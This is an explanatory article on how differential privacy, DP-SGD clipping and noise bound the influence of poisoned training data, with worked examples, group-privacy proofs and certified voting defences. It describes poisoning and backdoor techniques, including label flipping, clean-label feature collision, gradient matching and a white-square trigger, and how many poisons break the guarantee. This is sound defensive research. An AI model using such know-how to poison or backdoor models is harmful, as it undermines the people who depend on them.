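# Differential privacy and gradient clipping as limits on the influence of poisoned training data

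## What are data poisoning and differentially private training?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as they want. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of a training algorithm that limits how much any single example can change the outcome of training. Computer scientists devised it to protect the people whose records make up a dataset, but the limit also applies to a poisoned example. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives how much protection against poisoning follows from the definition of DP alone.

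Engineers mostly use DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) to train neural networks privately. It limits, or "clips", the size of each example's contribution to each model update, then adds random noise. Both steps also act on poisoned examples, so they can reduce an attack's effect even when the resulting privacy guarantee is too weak to prove anything about the attack.

### What the attacker controls

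Modern training sets are too large for anyone to vet. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two web-scale collections of captioned images, just by buying expired internet domains that the collections still pointed to. Data poisoning is older than such collections. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first cases to programs that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and to spam filters (2008).

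Ma and colleagues define an attacker who starts with a clean training set D of N examples and may change the features or label of an example, add new examples or delete existing ones, as long as no more than k items change in all. Here k is the poison count, and k/N is the poison fraction. Papers about attacks tend to fix the fraction. *Diversity Matters* (2026), for instance, sets a poisoning rate r, which gives the attacker a budget of rN examples, rounded down. Differential privacy uses the count instead. In a large dataset, a fraction that sounds negligible can be a large count. For example, 0.01% of 400 million examples is 40,000.

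A privacy guarantee holds no matter how much an attacker changes each of the k examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only change features and labels within set bounds from attackers who can replace training points with anything. The guarantee covers both kinds, so a poisoned example can be random pixels with a false label, or a value so extreme that no honest source would produce it.

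*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who prepares poisons offline and mixes them into the training data, but cannot edit the model's parameters or alter the training procedure. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks on the parameters. These are most common in federated learning, where many clients send a server their own updates to a shared model.

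How much the attacker knows varies from paper to paper. NIST's scale runs from white-box attackers, who know the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* has the public training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, optimizer or training procedure. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the entire dataset, the learning algorithm and the probability distribution of the noise it adds, but not the random values that will be drawn. Everything else can be public, but those values must stay unpredictable. Differential privacy is a guarantee about probabilities, and it would not apply to an attacker who could foresee the noise, because training would then be deterministic to them.

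### Four kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. The simplest example is label flipping, in which an attacker adds a few hundred legitimate emails labeled "spam" to a spam filter's training set, and the filter starts discarding legitimate emails. NIST classifies indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack because it makes the victim's service unreliable.

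Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs without changing its output on others. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested a very simple version. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, picked one digit from the test set, and replaced five training examples with incorrectly labeled copies of that digit.

Anyone who inspected those five copies would spot the false labels. Clean-label poisons avoid this because the attacker changes only the image and the label stays correct. This is realistic wherever the attacker supplies the images and someone else labels them. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular cat photograph as a dog. They take correctly labelled photographs of dogs and alter the pixels by amounts too small to notice. *SAGE* describes two established ways to choose the alterations.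 In feature collision, the altered photographs are close to the target cat in the model's internal representation, so the model learns to label that region "dog". In gradient matching, training on the altered photographs moves the model's parameters in a direction that serves the attacker's goal, here roughly the one that training on the cat labelled "dog" would produce.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Hong and colleagues built a simple one with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, by putting a white square in the top-left corner of 1% of the training images and labelling those images "coat". Such poisons train a model to label any image with the white square "coat" while classifying other images normally. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker needs control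 over test inputs as well as training data, in order to insert the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that because accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal a backdoor, researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. For targeted attacks, the same term means the share of attempts that succeed.

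These four categories overlap. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats the attacker's goal and the visibility of false labels as separate dimensions, and a backdoor attack can also be clean-label. The differences matter less in a mathematical treatment. Ma and colleagues describe every goal by a cost, a number that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the cost can be the model's error on the chosen inputs, measured against the attacker's labels. In an indiscriminate attack, it can be minus the model's error on a test set. The attacker then looks for the dataset within k changes of D that has the lowest cost, averaged over the noise in training.

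### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy began with databases. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, uses the example of an analyst who wants the average bill from a hospital's admission records. The published average should hardly depend on whether any one patient's record is included. In machine learning, the training set replaces the hospital records and the trained model's weights replace the average.

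Write M for a randomized training algorithm. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one example. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε and then adds at most δ. The inequality holds in both directions, since D and D′ are interchangeable. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics, while people who train deep networks accept values up to 10. The formal guarantee for a private neural network may therefore still allow one example to have a large influence.

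The term δ means that an outcome that would be impossible without a particular example can occur with probability up to δ when that example is included. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues justify this with a worst case. If each record had an independent chance δ of being exposed, the expected number of exposed records would be δN, which should be much smaller than one.

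The probability in this definition is over the randomness of training, not over the data. In DP-SGD, that randomness comes from the starting weights, the choice of examples for each batch and the noise. Training repeatedly on the same dataset with fresh random numbers produces a distribution of models, and differential privacy requires the distributions for D and D′ to overlap heavily. The definition applies even if the examples are dishonest or atypical. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explicitly allows for an adversary who controls some or even all of the records other than the one being protected. A guarantee that held only on average, for data from an honest source, would fail when an attacker picks the data. The guarantee concerns how often training goes wrong, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular finished model contains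 a backdoor.

"Differ in one example" can mean that D′ is D with one example added or removed (add/remove), or that D′ is the same size as D but has one example replaced (replacement). Some papers, including the benchmark *DPMLBench* (2023), call add/remove "unbounded" DP and replacement "bounded" DP. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. The same ε is therefore about twice as strong a guarantee under replacement.

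The definition of neighbouring datasets matters for poisoning because an attacker who inserts one example moves one add/remove step from the clean dataset, while an attacker who overwrites one example moves two, a removal and an insertion. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that researchers commonly report ε for add/remove, so readers must convert those figures before applying them to an attacker who overwrites data. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but NIST says standards are still lacking, and reporting ε without defining neighbouring datasets is an example of the problem. Definitions also differ in the unit they protect, which is usually a single example but sometimes everything one user contributed.

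If an algorithm is differentially private, anything computed from its output without going back to the data is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ. Researchers call this invariance to post-processing. The guarantee for the model's weights therefore also applies to the model's answer on any given photograph.

### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network has parameters θ, often millions of them, and a loss that measures its error on an example. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves θ a little way in the opposite direction. Gradients can be any length, so one unusual example can dominate a batch's average.

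Abadi and colleagues adapted earlier private versions of this procedure to deep networks. One step of their algorithm goes as follows.

1. Put each of the N training examples into the batch independently with probability γ, the sampling rate. The batch then holds γN examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C, the clipping norm, by multiplying g by min(1, C/‖g‖). A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
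4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size γN to get an average, and move θ in the opposite direction by that average times the learning rate.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that clipping prevents any one record from dominating the update, and that noise masks the record's remaining contribution.

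A model with two parameters can illustrate this. Suppose a batch has three clean examples, whose gradients are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), each of length 1. An attacker has added a fourth example with the gradient (−30, −40), of length 50. In this example, C = 1, σ = 1 and the expected batch size is 4.

| Batch | Sum | Sum divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean gradients only | (2.4, 1.4) | (0.60, 0.35) |
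| With the poison, no clipping | (−27.6, −38.6) | (−6.90, −9.65) |
| With the poison, each gradient clipped to 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.15) |
| The same, plus a noise draw of (0.7, −0.4) | (2.5, 0.2) | (0.63, 0.05) |

Without clipping, the poisoned example reverses the step and makes it about seventeen times as long, and the three clean examples have almost no effect. Clipping shrinks the poisoned gradient to (−0.6, −0.8), so the average still points roughly where the clean examples point. The poisoned example moves the average by (−0.15, −0.20), a shift of length 0.25. This is C divided by the batch size, which is the most any one example can move the average, however long its gradient was before clipping.

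Clipping limits the poison's influence by making long gradients no longer than the rest, so it has to be applied to each gradient before averaging. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping the average usually suffices when the purpose is unrelated to privacy, as it is for many engineers. That would not stop the poison in the table, because the average (−6.90, −9.65), cut to length 1, becomes about (−0.58, −0.81), which is almost exactly the attacker's direction. A very small C doesn't help by itself either. With C = 0.5, all four gradients in the example are half as long as with C = 1, so the poison's share of the average stays the same.

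The noise then blurs the shift that remains after clipping. After the division by 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate, the same size as the largest shift one example can cause. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the poison goes into the batch, and an observer who knows the other gradients sees only the noisy result. The observer's best possible guess would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The noise also obscures much of the useful signal in a batch this small, but it would not in a batch of a thousand, because the clean gradients add up while the standard deviation of the noise on the sum stays at σC.

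Poisoned gradients can be unusually long in real training as well as in the toy example. Hong and colleagues added 100 pictures of dresses with coats blended over them, all labelled "dress", to a training set of 10,800 and compared gradients throughout training. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the gap was wider when the poisons were added after the model had learned the clean data, because clean gradients are small by then. The poisoned gradients also tended to point in different directions from the clean ones. Based on these results, the researchers proposed "gradient shaping", a defence that limits the size of gradients and reduces their differences in direction, with or without a privacy guarantee. Unlike the attacker in the toy example, a real attacker cannot set a gradient directly and can only supply an example, whose gradient the victim's model determines.

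### From one step to a whole training run

Training takes thousands of steps, and an example can influence the model each time it appears in a batch. Composition describes how the privacy guarantee weakens when an algorithm uses the same data repeatedly. The simplest composition bound adds the parameters of each step, so two steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (2ε, 2δ)-private. This bound is too loose to be useful for deep learning, because 10,000 steps at ε = 0.02 each would give a total ε of 200.

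Two facts make the total privacy loss smaller than a simple sum over the steps. First, each example takes part in a given step only with probability γ, which for small ε multiplies that step's ε by roughly γ, an effect called amplification by sampling. Second, the noise is independent across steps and partly cancels, so all 10,000 steps are very unlikely to reveal as much as possible about the same example. The total therefore grows more like the square root of the number of steps than like the number itself.

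A privacy accountant does this sum properly. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate γ, the number of steps T and a chosen δ, and returns an ε for the whole run. To do this, it tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome under two neighbouring datasets. The loss is random because the outcome is random, and the accountant bounds how often it can be large. The clipping norm C is not an input. *Lap2* (2026) explains that DP-SGD scales its noise with C, so C drops out of the accounting, although it still has a large effect on what the model learns.

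The ε reported for a training run depends heavily on the accounting method. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant and compared it with the best general theorem then available, for a run with γ = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, in which each example enters about 100 batches. The older theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training. Later methods can give lower values still. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one pass through the data, accounting with Rényi DP, a close relative of the moments accountant, gives ε = 1.2, while a newer method based on the full distribution of the privacy loss gives 0.59. After 100 passes the figures are 4.95 and 4.62. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on one example's influence, and better accounting can lower it without any change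 to the model.

The reported ε can also be wrong. Most accountants assume that the algorithm draws each batch at random, as in step 1. Many training programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into batches, which is faster but has weaker best known guarantees. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Ponomareva and colleagues say it is common, though inaccurate, to train with shuffling and report the stronger guarantee calculated for random sampling. Anyone who relies on ε as a defence against an attacker has particular reason to check how the batches were drawn.

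Differential privacy limits poisoning because it bounds how much any one training example, including a poisoned one, can change the probability of a training outcome. Let S be the set of all models that do what an attacker wants, such as labeling one chosen photograph of a cat "dog". Suppose that training on the clean data yields a model in S 2% of the time. If the algorithm is private with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ under add/remove, then adding one poisoned example raises that to at most about 5.4%, however cleverly the attacker designed the example and whatever the attacker knows about the rest of the data. For k poisoned examples, a weaker version of the guarantee, called group privacy, applies.

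## How does a privacy guarantee limit what poisoned examples can do?

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one example, but most attackers control more than one. Group privacy extends the guarantee to k examples by applying the definition k times. Each application loosens the bound by another factor of e^ε, so the protection weakens exponentially as the attacker poisons more examples.

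### From one poisoned example to k

Let D₀ be the clean training set and D_k a poisoned version that differs from it in k examples. Make the attacker's changes one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Let S be the set of models that do what the attacker wants, and let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model in S. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the one before it, so

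pᵢ ≤ e^ε · pᵢ₋₁ + δ.

The argument works only if the guarantee holds for the partly poisoned datasets in the middle of the chain, even though nobody trains on them. This is why differential privacy has to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, not only realistic ones.

When δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy, k steps multiply the probability by e^ε k times:

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀.

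When δ is above zero, each step also adds δ, and every later step multiplies what the earlier steps added. After two steps the bound is e^(2ε)·p₀ + e^ε·δ + δ. After k steps the added terms form a geometric series, δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), and summing it gives

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Oprea and Jagielski state group privacy in this form. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) proves it with the same chain of datasets but rounds the last term up to k·e^(kε)·δ. In *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017), he notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k.

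Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and training on clean data produces the outcome the attacker wants 2% of the time. Each poisoned example can multiply that probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105.

| Poisoned examples | Attacker's outcome happens at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% |
| 1 | 2.21% |
| 2 | 2.44% |
| 3 | 2.70% |
| 4 | 2.98% |
| 5 | 3.30% |

With δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of zero, the extra term is 10⁻⁵ × (1 + 1.105 + 1.221 + 1.350 + 1.492), or about 0.006 percentage points, which hardly matters at k = 5.

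Under pure differential privacy, k and ε enter the bound only through their product, so five poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 give the same bound as one at ε = 0.5. If ε = 0.1 is defined for adding or removing one example, replacing five examples counts as ten changes (five removals and five additions), and the limit rises to 5.4%.

At k = 40, e^(kε) is about 55 and the upper bound on the attacker's success rate exceeds 100%. But the guarantee also limits how much poisoning can reduce the chance of a model that doesn't do what the attacker wants. Clean training produces such a model 98% of the time, and 40 poisoned examples can divide that figure by at most 55, to about 1.8%, so the attacker succeeds at most 98.2% of the time. This limit offers a defender little protection, but under pure differential privacy it never quite reaches 100%. Vadhan notes that any outcome that is possible on one dataset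 is possible on every other dataset of the same size, even if every row differs.

### A lower bound on the attacker's cost

Attackers' goals are often a matter of degree, such as raising a model's error as far as possible. Ma and colleagues handle this with the cost C described earlier, a number that is low when a trained model suits the attacker. Let J be the average of C over the randomness of training. For a learner with pure ε-differential privacy and a cost that is never negative, they prove that an attacker who changes k examples cannot get below

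J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof reduces costs to probabilities, in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold a, and consider the set of models whose cost is above a. This is a set of outcomes like any other, so differential privacy applies to it.
2. Changing one example can therefore make such models rarer by a factor of e^ε at most: P(C > a on clean data) ≤ e^ε · P(C > a on poisoned data).
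3. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral of P(C > a) over all thresholds a from zero upwards. Integrating both sides of the inequality gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned), for one changed example.
4. Repeating this along the chain of k datasets gives e^(kε).

The attacker wants high-cost models to become rare, and the guarantee limits how fast their probability can fall, whatever cost threshold is used. This requires no further assumptions about the learner or the cost.

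If the cost is never positive, the same argument gives J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean). For example, if the attacker sets the cost to minus the model's error, poisoning can increase the average error by a factor of at most e^(kε).

The two versions can give very different limits for the same attack. In the example with ε = 0.1 and k = 5, if the cost is 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, the average cost on clean data is 0.98. The theorem keeps it above 0.59 after poisoning, so the attacker may succeed up to 41% of the time. If the cost is instead 0 for a failure and −1 for a success, the theorem limits success to 3.3%, as in the table. Both limits are correct, but when the attacker's outcome is rare on clean data, the useful one comes from bounding how much the probability of success can rise, rather than how much the probability of failure can fall.

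Turned around, the theorem gives a minimum number of poisoned examples. To divide a non-negative cost by a factor τ, the attacker must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

examples, rounded up. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes, and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47. At ε = 1 the minimums are 1 and 5. These numbers do not depend on the size of the training set, so the guarantee gives no extra credit for a large dataset unless its owner uses the extra data to train with a smaller ε.

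### Why the protection runs out when δ is above zero

The theorem above requires δ = 0, which DP-SGD cannot provide because it uses Gaussian noise. Vadhan explains that a small shift in a Gaussian changes the density by an unbounded factor far out in the tail, so no finite ε covers every outcome. The parameter δ accounts for the outcomes in the tail.

Ma and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but they have to assume that the cost has a maximum, C_max. Without one, most of the average cost on clean data could come from extremely rare models with enormous costs, and a change of probability δ might be enough to remove them all. With a maximum, one changed example gives

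J(new) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(old) − C_max·δ).

Multiplying by e^(−ε) alone brings the cost closer to zero without ever reaching it. Subtracting a fixed amount at each step does reach zero, after a finite number of steps. The bound vanishes once

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) · J(clean) / (C_max·δ)).

If the attacker's cost is 1 on failure and 0 on success, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a clean cost of 0.98, the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that succeeds every time once the number of poisoned examples, k, reaches 93. Vadhan gives a simpler rule, that group privacy is trivial once k exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. In this example that threshold is 115, somewhat higher than the 93 from the exact calculation.

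A δ of only 10⁻⁵ grows large in fewer than a hundred steps because each step multiplies every earlier δ term by e^ε. If ε were zero, the terms would add up to kδ, and the attacker would need 100,000 examples. Because of this multiplication, cutting δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ raises the limit only from 93 examples to 185.

When the bound vanishes, ε and δ no longer rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist. How these limits compare with the number of examples real attackers control depends on the ε a model can tolerate, which the section on poison counts discusses.

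### Attacks on two private learners

To measure how close an actual attack comes to the bound, Ma and colleagues attacked private versions of two simple models: logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They made the models private with two methods simpler than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss before training. Output perturbation adds random noise to the weights after normal training.

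The attacker can alter k training examples but can't add or delete any. The attack first chooses which examples to alter. The more thorough of two methods lets every example move, with a penalty for distance, and selects the k that moved furthest. The attack then runs gradient descent on the chosen examples. It calculates how a small change to an example would affect the trained model and therefore the attacker's objective, moves the example slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats this thousands of times. After each step, it scales the example back to a permitted size so that no poisoned example stands out by its magnitude. In general, the most effective version combined the thorough selection method with random draws of the learner's noise. A simpler version ignored the noise and attacked the ordinary, non-private model.

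The main test used 317 synthetic two-dimensional points, split into two classes by a diagonal line. The researchers measured the attack's success on a second set of 317 points, split by a vertical line. The attack targeted logistic regression with objective perturbation at ε = 0.1. The researchers tried three attack goals, each scored so that a lower number is better for the attacker.

| Attacker's goal | Cost with 10 examples altered | Cost with all 317 altered |
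|---|---|---|
| Raise the model's loss on the second set (the cost is minus the loss) | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Lower the model's loss on the second set | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Bring the model's weights close to chosen values | 3.43 | 1.20 |

The researchers judged ten altered examples, about 3% of the data, too few to reduce the cost significantly. With that many, the theorem allows the cost to fall to 37% of its value on clean data. The cost fell steadily as the number of altered examples rose from 20 to 100.

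The bound becomes loose in the last column, where the attacker can alter all 317 training examples. The theorem allows a non-negative cost to fall to less than a ten-trillionth of its clean value, which is effectively zero, but the attack reached only 0.32 and 1.20.

In two tests on real data, the attacker had more modest goals. The first used records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, and the attacker wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attacker's loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for a patient the model is undecided about, and the attack pushed the average loss below that against both kinds of private learner. The second used 1,598 red wines and ridge regression at ε = 1, and the attacker wanted a high predicted score for one of the worst wines. Altering 100 wines, 6.3% of the data, reduced the attacker's loss effectively for both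 learners. The theorem rules out no outcome at ε = 1 and k = 100, so neither result contradicts it.

Ma and colleagues consistently found a gap between their attacks and the bound, and they write in the conference version of their paper that differential privacy seems substantially stronger in practice than in theory. They suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic because it depends only on the definition of privacy, not on how the particular learner works. Alternatively, they suggest, their attack may be too weak, and a better one would come closer to the bound.

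In a third test, with k = 100 altered examples, the researchers raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, and the attack's cost moved closer to the bound. For a non-negative cost, the bound at ε = 0.1 is already below 0.005% of the clean value, so raising ε could barely lower it further. The gap narrowed because the attack worked better when the learner added less noise.

At least part of the gap must therefore come from the noise. When the attacker wants to bring the weights close to chosen values, the attack is scored by half the average squared distance between the weights and those values, and random noise keeps that distance above zero whatever the attacker does. But the same noise keeps the weights away from the values that a clean dataset would have given, so an attack that falls short for this reason is not clear evidence of a good defence.

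### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers every attack that changes at most k examples, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, and the defender doesn't have to find the poisons or know that there are any. A defence that filters out suspicious data works only if the poisons differ from clean data in a way the filter can detect.

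The bound on poisoning also applies to every differentially private learner, so a new private algorithm needs no further proof. Only training has to be random. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that used differential privacy against altered test inputs, where the classifier also had to randomize its predictions.

### What it leaves out

The bound compares a model trained privately on poisoned data with one trained privately on clean data. If the clean model is poor, the poisoned one may be poor too, even if the poisoning has no effect. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model has ε = 0 and is immune to poisoning, but it is useless. Less extreme cases matter in practice. Suppose noise makes a private model trained on clean data give the attacker's answer for some photograph 40% of the time. Five poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 could raise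 this to 64%, making the wrong answer more likely than not.

Oprea and Jagielski object to using the theorem as an argument for private training, because someone choosing a defence wants to know how a private model compares with an ordinary one, and Ma and colleagues did not compare the two. They remark that if a model misclassifies a point, "it doesn't matter whether it was due to poisoning or privacy". In their own tests on handwritten 3s and 5s, ordinary logistic regression classified essentially every digit correctly. Logistic regression trained privately with objective perturbation was 97.2% accurate at ε = 2 and 91.4% accurate at ε = 0.5.

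A limit of 3.3% means the attack can still succeed in up to about one training run in thirty, and most organizations deploy a model after training it once, so a single unlucky run is enough. Retraining gives the attacker more chances if the poisons stay in the dataset. Over 20 independent runs, a 3.3% chance per run becomes a 49% chance that at least one model does what the attacker wants, compared with 33% if the data were clean. Combining the predictions of many runs makes the result depend less on any one run, and certificates for single predictions build on this idea.

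The guarantee gives less protection against an attacker who would accept any of many targets. It limits the probability of the attacker's outcome to a multiple of what that probability would be without poisoning, so it is useful only when the original probability is small. The original probability may be 2% if the attacker needs one particular photograph misclassified, but nearly 100% if any of a thousand photographs would do, because most models make at least one mistake in a thousand. In the second case, the bound rules out nothing.

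**Changes to the test input.** A backdoor attacker alters the test input as well as the training data. The guarantee still applies to each fixed input, including one that carries a trigger. If a model trained on clean data would almost never label a photograph of a cat with a white square in the corner as a dog, a few poisoned examples cannot make that answer common. But the attacker chooses how to alter the photograph, and some small alterations fool even a model trained on clean data. The wrong answer is then likely even without poisoning. Group privacy does not limit how much the model's answer can change when the input changes.

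Researchers have recently begun to bound the effects of changes to the training data and the test input together. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit how many training examples an attacker may alter and how far the attacker may move those examples' features, their labels and the test input. Their defence trains on random samples of the data and can add noise to the features, the labels and the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) keeps DP-SGD for training, adds Gaussian noise to the test input, and calculates one guarantee for both steps. It also replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with the smallest valid δ for each ε, which gives tighter limits than the group privacy formula.

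## How is the limit turned into a certificate for a single prediction?

Group privacy limits how often training on poisoned data produces a model that suits the attacker. Someone who uses a classifier usually cares more narrowly about whether poisoning changed the answer for a particular input. A certificate for that input is a proof that no attack on k or fewer training examples, for a given k, can change the answer. Differential privacy yields such proofs if the defender trains many private models on the same data and takes a majority vote.

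### Voting over private models

Private training is random, so newly trained models may assign the same input x, such as a photograph of a dog, to different classes. The probability of each class depends only on the training data, the algorithm and x. A classifier that always returns the most probable class is therefore deterministic. Certifying its prediction for x means showing that k changes to the training data cannot make a different class the most probable.

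*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes the same idea for attackers who flip labels. Rosenfeld and his collaborators trained an ensemble of classifiers, each on a copy of the data with randomly flipped labels, and had the classifiers vote on each prediction. The larger the winning margin, the more flipped labels they could certify the prediction against. Differential privacy uses randomness inside the training algorithm instead of random label flips, and the proof covers any change to an example, not just to its label.

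Suppose there are two classes, training has pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, and 90% of models call the photograph a dog. By post-processing, the privacy guarantee for the weights also applies to the models' answers. Changing k training examples can therefore raise the probability of "cat" from 10% to at most 10% × e^(0.1k), which stays below one half up to k = 16. At k = 16, a single model might be wrong almost half the time, but the vote would still return "dog". With more than two classes, the defender compares the winning class's lowest possible probability after poisoning with the highest possible probability of any other class.

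The defender can compute the certificate without clean data. If the poisoned dataset is within k changes of the clean one, the clean one is also within k changes of the poisoned one. A certificate computed on the poisoned data therefore covers the unknown clean dataset too, which means that training on the clean data would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote is both correct and provably unchanged by k poisoned examples.

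### How sampling limits the certificate

Nobody can calculate the class probabilities of a neural network exactly, so the defender trains n models and counts their votes. If the true probability of "dog" is p, all n models predict "dog" with probability pⁿ. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), a unanimous vote would occur less than once in a thousand attempts, so a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of 0.001^(1/n) on p with 99.9% confidence. This limit is about 0.933 for n = 100 and 0.993 for n = 1,000. For n = 10 it is only 0.501, so the defender can prove almost nothing with ten private models, even when they all agree.

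The certificate has to use this lower limit, so the number of trained models limits how many poisoned examples it can cover. In the example with pure differential privacy and ε = 0.1, the certificate covers 20 changes when 100 models all agree and 42 when 1,000 models all agree.

Any disagreement among the models lowers the limit further. If 950 of 1,000 models predict "dog", the limit is about 0.925, slightly lower than the limit for 100 models that all agree. The confidence level applies to each input separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 test images at 99.9% confidence should allow for about ten certificates that rest on an unlucky sample of models.

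### A tighter bound from Gaussian differential privacy

DP-SGD does not provide pure differential privacy, and the guarantee from the group privacy formula with a positive δ weakens quickly as k grows. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy in a way that handles groups better. They consider an observer who sees the outcome of training and must guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The observer can mistake the first dataset for the second, or the second for the first. Making one mistake rarer makes the other more common, and a curve called the trade-off function gives the lowest possible rate of one for each rate of the other.

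An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if this guessing game is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from N(0,1) or N(μ,1), two bell curves of the same width whose centres are μ apart. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 essentially non-private. The toy training step in the first section, where an observer could detect the poisoned example with 69% accuracy, corresponds to μ = 1.

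To derive the bound on poisoning, we use the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Φ, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

1. Let S be any set of outcomes, with probability p₀ on clean data and p₁ after one change. An observer could guess "changed" whenever the outcome is in S.
2. This observer wrongly guesses "changed" with probability p₀ and wrongly guesses "clean" with probability 1 − p₁.
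3. For two bell curves μ apart, the lowest possible rate of the second mistake is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p₀) − μ). Under μ-GDP, 1 − p₁ cannot be lower than this.
4. Rearranging gives p₁ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ).

One changed example can therefore raise Φ⁻¹ of the probability by at most μ. A second change can raise it by another μ, so after k changes

p_k ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

This is the group privacy theorem of Dong and colleagues: an algorithm that is μ-GDP for one example is kμ-GDP for a group of k. In a vote between two classes, the losing class starts at 1 − p, where p is the majority's probability, and it stays below one half as long as

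k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ.

With more classes, the condition is k < (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))/(2μ), where p₁ and p₂ are now the clean probabilities of the winner and the runner-up.

For μ = 0.1, the sampling limit then works out as follows.

| Models trained, all in agreement | Majority probability at least | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 31 |

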